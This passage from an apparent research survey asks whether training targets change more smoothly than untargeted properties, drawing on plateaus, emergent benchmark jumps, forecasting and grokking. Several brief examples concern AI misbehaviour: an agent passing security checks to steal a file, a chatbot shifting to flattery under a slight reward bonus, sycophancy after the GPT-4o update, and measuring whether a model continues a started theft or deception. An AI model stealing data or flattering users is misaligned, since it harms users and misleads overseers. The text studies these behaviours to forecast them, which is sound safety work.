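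Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, partly address the worry about noise. They tracked the probability of the correct next word on single prompts in ten training runs for each of five Pythia sizes. The probability stayed very small and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, at different times in different runs. Averaging the ten runs would have made the change look much more gradual than it was in any one of them.

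Other theorists have derived smooth totals in different ways. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) points out that sudden steps can add up to any learning curve that only goes down, so their sum is a power law only if the data have the right statistics. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) adds that the number of tasks has to be large. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. It proposes a rival model in which the number of learned skills grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the total is smooth in both models.

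A smooth curve is therefore poor evidence for quanta. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) identifies three mechanisms that produce curves of the same shape and concludes that the shape doesn't reveal how a learner works inside.

Averaging can smooth a quantity whether or not training optimizes it, which matters for Christiano's rule. An index of 1,000 bad habits that don't count toward the loss would also change smoothly if the habits appeared at different times. And a single skill can appear suddenly even though it counts toward the loss. On this account, the loss is smooth because it averages over many skills, and people mistake this smoothness for an effect of optimization.

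### Tasks that need every step

Some quantities change abruptly even though everything beneath them improves steadily. If a task has ten steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the whole task is:

P = p¹⁰

Raising p from 0.70 to 0.95 raises P from about 3% to about 60%. If p rises at a constant rate from 0 to 1, 65% of the increase in P comes in the last tenth of the rise, so the abruptness of P is 0.65 and the abruptness of p is 0.1. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the more general point that a sharp change in accuracy doesn't imply that any individual component changed sharply.

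Whether a sudden jump reflects the behaviour itself or only the scoring depends on whether partial success matters. An AI agent that must pass ten security checks to steal a file steals nothing if it fails the tenth, so the sudden rise in thefts is real. A model that gets nine digits of a ten-digit sum right has nearly solved the problem, and its score jumps only because exact-match scoring gives no credit for nearly correct answers.

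Even where the jump is real, where it occurs depends on the setup. If the agent can retry each failed step once, the same improvement in p raises the chance of success from 39% to 98%. If the steps aren't independent because one underlying weakness makes them all fail together, P equals p and there is no jump. Few real tasks satisfy the assumptions behind the formula's exact numbers, so it is best read as a warning that small gains may compound.

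Baherwani and colleagues found something like a real conjunction inside language models. One of their tasks, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, required two kinds of attention head, the parts of a model that draw information from earlier words. One kind draws from the previous word, and the other copies a word from an earlier repetition. Transplanting the attention patterns of a few heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it recovered most of the ability, and transplanting more heads had a stronger effect.

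A quantity that training optimizes can also change abruptly if it depends on several steps all succeeding. Suppose reinforcement learning rewards an agent only for finishing a ten-step task, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The target is then P = p¹⁰, the probability of finishing the task. Raising p by one percentage point adds only about 0.0002 percentage points to P when p is 0.3, but about four when p is 0.9. The training signal is almost absent at first and becomes strong later, so P should rise slowly for a long time and then quickly.

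Pretraining largely avoids this because its loss uses a logarithm. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so −ln P equals −10 ln p, which falls from 3.6 to 0.5 as p rises from 0.70 to 0.95. Improving any one step lowers the loss, even if the others still fail. This comes from the metric, so the logarithm of a side property's probability would behave the same way.

### Plateaus and drops in the loss itself

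Theory older than the current debate predicts that the loss itself should plateau and then drop. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, which pass their input through several layers that only multiply and add. Such a network can represent only functions that a single layer could, but it learns very differently.

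In the simplest case, the input passes through two weights, a and b, and the network has to make their product u = ab equal to some correct value s. Training changes a at a rate proportional to b, and b at a rate proportional to a. If both start at the same small value:

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

τ is a constant that sets the unit of time. While u is tiny, its growth rate is tiny too, because each weight has almost nothing to multiply. With s = 1, τ = 1 and u starting at one millionth, u takes 5.8 units of time to reach 10% of its correct value and only another 2.2 to reach 90%. The error that training is minimizing stays above 81% of its starting value for the first 5.8 units, then falls to 1% in the next 2.2. A single-layer network with the same task has no plateau, and would reach 90% after 2.3 units.

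This is consistent with the first rate equation because the network starts near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero even though some directions lead to lower loss. |∇L|² is therefore small at first and large later. When the data contain several patterns, the network learns each in a time inversely proportional to its strength s, and the loss can fall in steps.

Later work has extended the result beyond linear networks, although the proofs cover only special cases. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) describe two-layer networks whose weights start out very small. During a plateau, inactive neurons slowly turn towards a useful direction, then one of them grows rapidly and the loss drops. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that the randomness of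 real training doesn't fundamentally change the pattern in linear networks.

However, *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) notes that applying this theory to transformers, the networks behind today's language models, has required unrealistic assumptions such as starting weights close to zero. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody had proved that the pattern continues throughout training, especially in deeper networks. Still, *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reports that researchers have seen staircase losses in several kinds of image-recognition network.

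Sparse parity is a harder case for Christiano's rule. The network receives a string of, say, 50 bits and must output whether the number of ones in three particular but unknown positions is odd or even. The three positions could be any of 19,600 sets. A guess based on two of the right positions and one wrong one agrees with the correct answer exactly half the time, so partial knowledge of the positions doesn't improve accuracy.

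Barak, Edelman and colleagues (*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, 2022) found that many kinds of network make no visible progress on this problem for a long time, then solve it as their error falls rapidly. They also proved that one idealized network has an error of 49% or more for nearly all of its training, when random guessing would give 50%. In that network, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the others, the same kind of multiplication that delays learning in deep linear networks.

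From the start, the gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant positions, and training gradually amplifies the difference, so the network isn't searching at random during the plateau. Barak and colleagues tracked this by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values. Contrary to Christiano's rule, the loss, which training optimized, changed abruptly, while this distance, which training didn't target, changed gradually. Some of the wider networks they tried had no plateau, so the abruptness doesn't depend on the task alone.

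Theories of plateaus are compatible with theories of smooth loss. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) models each skill as following the S-shaped curve of a deep linear network, which gives the quantization model a mechanism for its sudden steps. A loss that training optimizes can therefore plateau and then drop if it is made up of one such skill, or fall smoothly if it is made up of thousands learned at different times.

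### Small changes in reward

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) presents a theory in which the optimized quantity changes smoothly even when the best possible behaviour changes abruptly. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question plainly or with flattery, and both answers earn a reward of 1. If the developers add a bonus of 0.001 for flattery, the highest available reward rises only from 1 to 1.001, but the best behaviour may switch from no flattery to flattery every time.

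Xu proves this in general. If no individual reward changes by more than ε, the best achievable total changes by at most:

ε / (1 − γ)

γ is a number between zero and one that determines how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, the best total can move by no more than ten times the change in reward. The behaviour that achieves this total has no such limit when two or more actions are tied for best. The total is a maximum over all behaviours, and a maximum moves continuously even when a different behaviour takes over as the best one. Averaging plays no part in this, and neither does the choice of metric.

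But this argument applies only to the total. If a reward adds up correctness and brevity, a small change in their weights can move the optimum from long, correct answers to short, careless ones. Correctness would then drop sharply even though it is part of the reward. Components of the target can therefore change as abruptly as properties that are not scored at all.

The result also depends on perfect optimization. Developers can add a bonus for varied behaviour, known as entropy regularization. Xu proves that this makes behaviour change continuously with the reward, though it reduces performance somewhat. In the flattery example, the chatbot would flatter users about 50% of the time with a strong bonus, and could still flatter them almost always with a very weak one.

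Xu compares models that have finished training on slightly different rewards, so the theory doesn't describe how a model changes from one training step to the next. It is more relevant to successive releases of a product, such as the GPT-4o update, where OpenAI adjusted the reward and sycophancy rose. If flattering and plain answers had earned nearly equal reward before the update, a modest adjustment could have had a large effect, but nobody has shown that they did.

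### When target status matters in itself

Optimizing a quantity therefore constrains it in two ways. In idealized training the loss can't rise, and the highest achievable total reward can't jump when the reward function changes only slightly. Neither constraint guarantees that the quantity changes gradually over a training run. Where the loss does change gradually, averaging and the logarithm are enough to explain it, and they would smooth an untargeted quantity just as well.

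If the loss changes smoothly because it is a broad average, a single skill scored by the loss should appear about as suddenly as a single unscored habit, and a broad average of unscored habits should be about as smooth as the loss. If the loss changes smoothly because training optimizes it, the scored skill should change more gradually than the unscored habit, even when both are measured with the same metric. None of the theories discussed here gives a reason to expect that difference within a training run.

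These arguments suggest that the stage of training matters. The pretraining loss combines a wide range of predictions and scores each one separately. A reinforcement learning reward may cover a single kind of task and arrive only when the whole task is done. Such a reward has little averaging to smooth it and no logarithm to divide up the credit, so it should jump more often than the pretraining loss, even though training optimizes both.

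## Benchmark scores across model sizes and the choice of metric

Most of the debate about abrupt change in language models concerns finished models of different sizes. Pretraining loss, the quantity that training optimizes, falls smoothly as models grow. Scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as arithmetic or general knowledge, are often less regular. Some stay flat over a wide range of sizes and then rise sharply, as Christiano's rule would suggest for quantities that training doesn't directly optimize.

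Training partly targets benchmark scores, because web text contains sums and exam questions along with their answers. Many benchmarks are therefore closer to components of the loss than to properties it doesn't target. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how much of the difference in abruptness between benchmark scores and the loss comes from the models and how much from the scoring method.

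### Abilities that seemed to appear at a certain size

Wei and colleagues collected test results from five families of language models and plotted each finished model as one point, showing its score against its training computation. They looked for scores that stayed near random guessing up to some scale and then rose well above it. Their main examples used few-shot prompting, in which the tester shows the model a few solved examples and then asks a new question, without further training.

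One example was a set of short arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2×10²² arithmetic operations (FLOPs) to train. Google's LaMDA models didn't improve in the same way until 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOPs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On TruthfulQA, which is closer to the concerns of AI safety because it tests whether a model answers questions truthfully, Gopher models scored at chance until the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20% above it.

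Graphs of benchmark scores against model size have few points in the range where scores rise. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 13-fold gap in training computation, so a rise in score between those sizes could be steep or gradual. The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

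Wei and colleagues also suspected that scoring contributed to the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell with model size even among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they considered the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation at best, since jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where answers have no parts to score separately.

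### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metric is the main cause. Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award for this work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They start from a loss per token that falls smoothly with the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N/c)^α

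Here c is a positive constant and α a negative one. The model then gives the right token a probability of p = e^(−L(N)). If an answer has k tokens, and the model gets each one right independently, then:

share of answers that are entirely right ≈ p^k

average number of wrong tokens ≈ k(1 − p)

The first line is the same product that makes ten-step tasks improve late. The researchers acknowledge that real errors aren't independent, but treating them as independent gives curves that look like the published ones.

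Suppose that each digit is one token, that the loss per digit is 2 for a model with 100 million parameters, and that it halves with every tenfold increase in size. For sums with five-digit answers, the formulas give:

| Parameters | Loss per digit | One digit right | Whole answer right | Wrong digits out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 | 14% | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
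| 10 billion | 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 100 billion | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 1 trillion | 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |

On a test of 100 questions, the first model would nearly always score zero, and the second would score zero about half the time. A small test therefore makes the accuracy curve look flatter at the start than it is.

The example also shows that a property can change abruptly without surprising a forecaster. With a window of one tenfold step, a quarter of this range, abruptness is 0.47 for whole answers and 0.33 for wrong digits. It is highest for the loss, at 0.53, because more than half of the fall comes in the first step. The loss seems easier to predict because it changes most among the small models, where a forecaster can pick up the trend. Whole-answer accuracy barely improves until the models are large.

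To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, the share of exactly correct answers jumped with model size, as in earlier reports. The researchers then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct the answer. On that metric, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the small models gave exact answers more often than chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

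This is good evidence that the small models could already do some arithmetic, but weaker evidence that performance improves smoothly with size, because there were only four models and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

For BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues relied mostly on published scores. Of 39 metrics, at most five showed possible jumps. In one researcher's hand-annotated list of emergent abilities, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of cases: exact string match, which requires the whole output to be right, and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. That share is weaker evidence without the proportion of all BIG-Bench results that use these two metrics, since very common metrics would account for most of the jumps even if they caused none of them. But Schaeffer and colleagues also took tasks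 on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

The argument that all-or-nothing grading explains abrupt jumps works better for exact match than for multiple choice. A multiple-choice question flips abruptly from wrong to right when the correct option becomes the most probable. But a benchmark averages hundreds of questions, so its score jumps only if many of them flip at about the same model size, which all-or-nothing grading doesn't explain.

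Their last experiment produced jumps on purpose, in image models where nobody had reported any. They built autoencoders of different sizes, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. As the networks got larger, the average squared error of the reconstructions fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a cutoff they chose rose sharply. Image classifiers gave a similar result when they awarded a point only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

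The autoencoders are especially useful for judging Christiano's rule because developers train them specifically to reconstruct images. Changes in reconstruction looked smooth on one metric and abrupt on another, even though the networks and outputs were the same.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that chance could produce some of the reported cases of emergent abilities, since BIG-Bench's roughly 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families allow up to 88,000 combinations in which to find a jump. They didn't claim that language models can never have such abilities.

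### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

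On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to rise. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese), and GSM8K (school math problems) in both English and Chinese translation.

A threshold in loss can look like a threshold in size. With the amount of training text fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters as follows:

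L(N) = L_∞ + (N₀/N)^α

If an ability starts to improve when the loss falls to η, it starts to improve at a model size of N₀(η − L_∞)^(−1/α), where L_∞ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model, and N₀ and α are positive constants. A smaller model can reach the same loss if it is trained on more or better data. This would explain how LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU.

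To answer Schaeffer's objection, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with a continuous metric, the probability that the model gave to the right option, and it still turned upward at the same threshold. The Brier score started improving before the threshold, but they argued that this early improvement doesn't show that the model got better at answering questions. Suppose an exam has four options per question, and each is right equally often. A model that always puts 100% on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better, while a model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. The second model is better calibrated, but it can't answer any more questions than the first.

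Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to LaMDA. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided their Brier scores by the number of options. If so, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. The smooth curves would then mostly show small models approaching the level of guessing, and the ability would still appear only in the largest model.

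This is a strong reply for multiple-choice tests, but it shows a change in slope at the threshold rather than a jump, since scores rose gradually past that point. Du and colleagues also report continuous metrics only for the two exams, so the threshold in GSM8K could still be partly due to exact-match scoring.

Du and colleagues' results also count against a simple form of Christiano's rule. None of the 12 benchmarks was part of the training objective, yet eight improved smoothly. Du and colleagues suspect that these eight differ from the other four in difficulty. Format is a less likely explanation, because RACE, a multiple-choice reading test with prompts much like MMLU's, improved from the start.

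### One size, two outcomes

Zhao and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the outcome at a given size is partly luck. Their 200 addition models of each size had split into successes and failures. To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had caused the split, they switched to a continuous metric, the loss on the worst-predicted digit of each answer, and the models still formed two groups.

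Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next size up. A developer who trains a single model at each size has a 42% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like a sudden breakthrough, and a 12% chance of seeing the reverse. An average over many runs would show a steady improvement instead.

The share of successful runs didn't always grow gradually, however. On addition, successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers, while the typical run began to succeed only at a larger size. Zhao and colleagues interpret the three-layer threshold as the minimum capacity the task requires.

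The researchers found similar groups in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They made 80 copies, reset the last layers of each to random values, and retrained them on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all copies scored around 25% or better.

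In a third experiment, they trained small models to turn statements into questions, for example "The dog has eaten" into "Has the dog eaten?" The examples fitted two rules equally well, one based on grammatical structure, as in English, and one based only on word order. On test sentences where the rules give different answers, a model scores 100% if it uses the first rule and 0% if it uses the second. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%. Among 80 models with six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%.

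This last experiment comes close to measuring a side property, because the question examples don't favour either rule. The other training sentences do influence which rule models learn. Adding more sentences that suggested the grammatical rule made models more likely to learn it, but a few models still learned the wrong rule even when all the other sentences were of that kind.

### Comparing like with like

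Side properties appear to change more abruptly than loss partly because they are usually counts of yes-or-no outcomes, while loss is a continuous average. The autoencoders show how large this measurement effect can be.

Some changes remain abrupt when the metrics match. Du's thresholds appear in the probability of the right answer, and Zhao's groups appear in the loss. Baherwani and colleagues found that the probability of a single correct word jumped during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps.

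But these remaining cases don't distinguish untargeted properties from the ones training optimizes. Pretraining directly scores the single words that Baherwani and colleagues tracked, and Zhao and colleagues put MMLU questions into the training mixture. The cases all concern particular skills, whereas the pretraining loss averages over all the training text.

One practical difference between the loss and untargeted properties is that developers choose training settings, such as the size of each update, to make the loss as low as possible. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this tuning affects the curve of loss against scale. The researchers trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and fitted a scaling law, the formula that relates loss to scale, to the best runs. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible. With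 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and only with 256 was it accurate.

Loss thus changes smoothly across model sizes partly because researchers choose the best of many runs. The lowest loss out of 256 runs varies much less from one search to the next than the loss of a single run does from run to run. Researchers don't select those runs for their scores on an untargeted property, so its curve keeps all the noise. The effect should be largest for small models, which are the hardest to tune. Only 7.9% of the settings gave a nearly optimal loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

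### Forecasting scores from the loss

For a developer, whether a curve is predictable matters more than whether it is steep. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual forecasting method, which is to predict the loss from the planned amount of computation, then the benchmark score from the loss.

The second step, predicting benchmark scores from the loss, often fails. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Scores on the other 28 showed five irregular patterns: sudden improvement, decline, a change of direction, erratic variation or no trend. A score can therefore be hard to predict even if it doesn't change abruptly.

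Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell as models grew in one study but improved steadily in another. The two studies differed in details such as model design, question wording and the number of answer choices, so some of the irregularity comes from the test setup rather than the skill.

These failures are compatible with the close link between loss and ability that Du and colleagues found, because a forecaster who has seen only the flat part of a curve of scores against loss doesn't know where it will turn. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a similar link for models with the same training data, even for capabilities that nobody could have predicted. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found such a link on every task for models with 14 to 600 million parameters.

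A lower loss does not always mean better task performance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that in machine translation the loss can keep falling while the translations get worse. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty of predicting task performance to averaging the loss. Standard forecasts assume that one average loss is enough to predict every task and that each score follows the same S-shaped curve. The paper instead proposes giving the forecasting model the losses on individual tokens, which keep information that the average loses.

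The Delphi models allow a fairly direct comparison between forecasts of the training target and forecasts of a benchmark. Delphi is a family of open language models trained with one recipe, using from 3×10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. *Meta Models* (2026) used the runs up to 3×10²⁰ FLOPs to predict the loss of the larger ones. For the largest model, which used 333 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit, the best method was off by 0.032, or about 3% in the typical probability of the right token. A standard scaling law did worse, with an average error of 0.149, or about 16%, across the larger runs.

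van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tried to predict the same largest model's score on GSM8K, which was 25.9%. A standard forecast from models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs was 13 points too low, so it missed about half of the true score. Including models of up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points. The target was clearly easier to forecast than the benchmark.

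The main obstacle was that every model below 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%, which left almost no trend to extend. The researchers got around this by making the test easier. They showed the model part of a worked solution, or hid some of the solution's words, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence the choice of each word. With half of the solution's words hidden, every model from 9×10¹⁸ FLOPs upward scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints became more generous, and they fitted a single formula to all the results:

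accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + e^−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

C is the logarithm of the training computation and H is the amount of help. A and B are the upper and lower limits of the S-shaped curve, F is a floor below which the score can't fall, and the β's are constants. Because C and H enter the same sum, extra help has the same effect as a larger model. The scores of small models with help therefore provide information about the scores of large models without it. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

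The forecast with hints from a stronger model, fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, predicted the largest Delphi model's score to within 3 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The most extreme case was the Qwen2.5 family on AIME, a mathematics competition. A standard forecast from the two smallest models put the 32-billion-parameter model's score near 100%, but the actual score was 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

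GSM8K is one of the benchmarks on which Du and colleagues found a threshold, so this result bears on the argument over emergence. The forecasts still predicted accuracy, so the improvement didn't come from switching to a more lenient metric. The small models were improving steadily on these problems, but the unaided test was too hard to show it. Random variation between runs mattered too, as Zhao's results would suggest. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra copies of many of the Delphi models and averaged their scores. Without the extra copies, the mean forecast error was 10.2 points instead of 3.3.

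The method needs problems with verified solutions, which exist for school mathematics but not for most kinds of misconduct. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying the first part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it. A safety team could in principle similarly start a model partway through a theft or a deception and measure how often it continues. Van Adrichem and colleagues recommend applying hints to safety tests but haven't yet tried it.

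## Sudden learning in small, controlled training runs

Researchers can't tell from a finished model whether it learned a skill suddenly or gradually. Small networks are well suited to studying this because researchers can save them often during training, retrain them with one thing changed and work out how they do a task. The best-known sudden change in such networks is grokking, a jump in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has learned its training examples. Grokking seems to fit Christiano's rule well, because training scores the network only on the training examples.

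### A late jump on unseen examples

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*, where they trained small transformers to fill in arithmetic tables. One task was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96, like hours on a clock. The table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on a random half of them. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to work out from the examples how the numbers relate.

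The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. It made hardly any progress on the other half until step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Its loss on the unseen half rose for most of the first 100,000 steps.

The delay depended strongly on the amount of training data. On a task about combining permutations, when the training set held 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, the two accuracies rose more closely together.

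### Gradual changes inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and then worked out how the finished network did it. The network represents each number as an angle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score built from waves of the form:

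cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/113

Each wave is highest when c is the right answer. If the network used only one whole number k, some wrong answer would always score within 0.2% of the right one. The network therefore adds waves for five values of k, which peak together only at the right answer.

This let the researchers measure how much of the method was present earlier in training. The "restricted loss" is the loss after deleting everything from the network's output except the five waves. The "excluded loss" is the loss on the training examples after deleting only those waves, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory.

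The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and trained for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Nanda and colleagues divide its learning into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss fell, while loss on unseen sums stayed high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary losses stayed flat |
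| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The network shed its memorized answers, and loss on unseen sums dropped suddenly |

The network had therefore learned the general method well before the visible jump. But Nanda and colleagues could define these measures only after studying the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come. Some internal quantities also changed sharply. For example, the sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and then steeply during cleanup.

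How abrupt the jump looks also depends on the axis here. On a linear axis, the drop in loss on unseen sums took about 12% of the run, while memorization took less than 4%, so the property that training optimized changed more abruptly. On a logarithmic axis, the drop covers about 4% of the range and memorization up to 68%. The same is true of Power's division task, where the improvement on unseen entries was spread over as much as 90% of the steps. In both experiments, the improvement on unseen examples came very late on either axis, but it was steeper than the improvement on the training examples only on a logarithmic axis.

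### Whether weight decay makes generalization a target

Nanda's network trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This has roughly the same effect as replacing the loss L with:

L + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights)

λ is the strength of the weight decay. Memorizing the examples and learning the general method both give a low L, but the general method does so with smaller weights, so it scores better on the full objective. If this account is right, accuracy on unseen examples is a correlate of what training optimizes, not a free property.

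There is good evidence that weight decay matters. Nanda's network never generalized when the researchers removed weight decay without replacing it. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that weight decay affected whether and when networks grokked more than depth or architecture did. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derived a formula in which the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay when weight decay is weak, and the delays he measured in modular addition followed it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the idea that the two solutions compete under weight decay also correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network loses the ability to generalize when it continues training on too few examples.

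But grokking can happen without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their division run. Nanda's networks also grokked with dropout instead, which randomly switches off neurons during training. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), networks generalized late under a different penalty, even as the usual measure of weight size increased. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and stops the network from lowering its loss just by scaling up its weights.

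*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) explains grokking without weight decay in a model simple enough to solve. Each example has one weak feature that always indicates the right label and hundreds of random features that correlate with the training labels by chance. The network quickly fits most of the training labels using the random features. Its weight on the reliable feature is the product of two other weights, so it grows slowly at first, as in deep linear networks. This slow phase lasts longer when the feature is weaker.

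One experiment used 400 examples and 360 random features. The random features couldn't reproduce the labels exactly, so some training loss remained even when training accuracy was high, and reducing this loss kept strengthening the reliable feature. Weight decay could also prevent grokking. When the reliable feature was very weak, a weight decay of 0.001 was enough to stop the network from ever learning to use it.

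Even without weight decay, the training loss can push towards generalization after the network has classified every training example correctly, because the loss can still fall once accuracy reaches 100%. Grokking is therefore weaker evidence for Christiano's rule than it first appears, because the late jump is in generalization, which the objective was promoting all along.

### When every example is new

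Nanda and colleagues also trained a small transformer on five-digit addition in two ways. With only 700 training sums, it grokked, and its loss on unseen sums dropped sharply after a delay. In the other version, they generated new sums at every step, so the network almost never saw the same sum twice and its training loss was effectively its loss on unseen sums. The training loss had sharp drops as the network learned one digit of the answer after another. The drop for one digit, around step 270, didn't show in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of another digit's drop.

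This comes close to the comparison needed to test Christiano's rule. Both runs involve the same skill, but training scores only the 700 sums in one run and constantly scores new sums in the other. The change was sharp in both. Nanda and colleagues found the same pattern on two other tasks, including continuing a repeated sequence. However, the runs also differ in how much data the network sees. The researchers also didn't measure how steep the drops were, so scoring the skill directly might still make the change somewhat more gradual.

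In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu looked more closely at a plateau of this kind. They trained a network to take 16 numbers and output the first, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The network saw new sequences at every step and trained without weight decay. The loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly.

In this experiment, the target changed abruptly. Of two properties that the loss didn't score, one also changed quickly and the other changed gradually. The network began repeating itself, and within about 50 steps, around 80% of its outputs matched the next one. This repetition faded as performance improved. The share of the network's attention on the relevant inputs rose gradually from near zero to about 0.8, and much of this rise came before the loss dropped. Multiplying the attention on those inputs by ten from the start of training shortened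 the plateau, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it.

### Sudden drops in language-model training

Language models train mostly on text they haven't seen before, so sudden learning can show up in their training loss too. The clearest case is learning to continue a repeated sequence. Attention heads called induction heads do this by copying from an earlier repetition. They depend on heads in an earlier layer that draw information from the previous token, so an ordinary one-layer model can't form them.

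Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how well the model uses earlier text. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 units of loss during an early window when the loss curve has a small bump, then stayed roughly constant. Induction heads formed in the same window, which covered 1 to 2% of training for the large models.

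Some predictions got worse at the same time. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the model became less able to predict "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them. One-layer models then improved as well, and deeper models improved earlier. This is good evidence that induction heads caused the improvement in small models. The match in timing is less convincing for large models, because the researchers had only 15 checkpoints for them.

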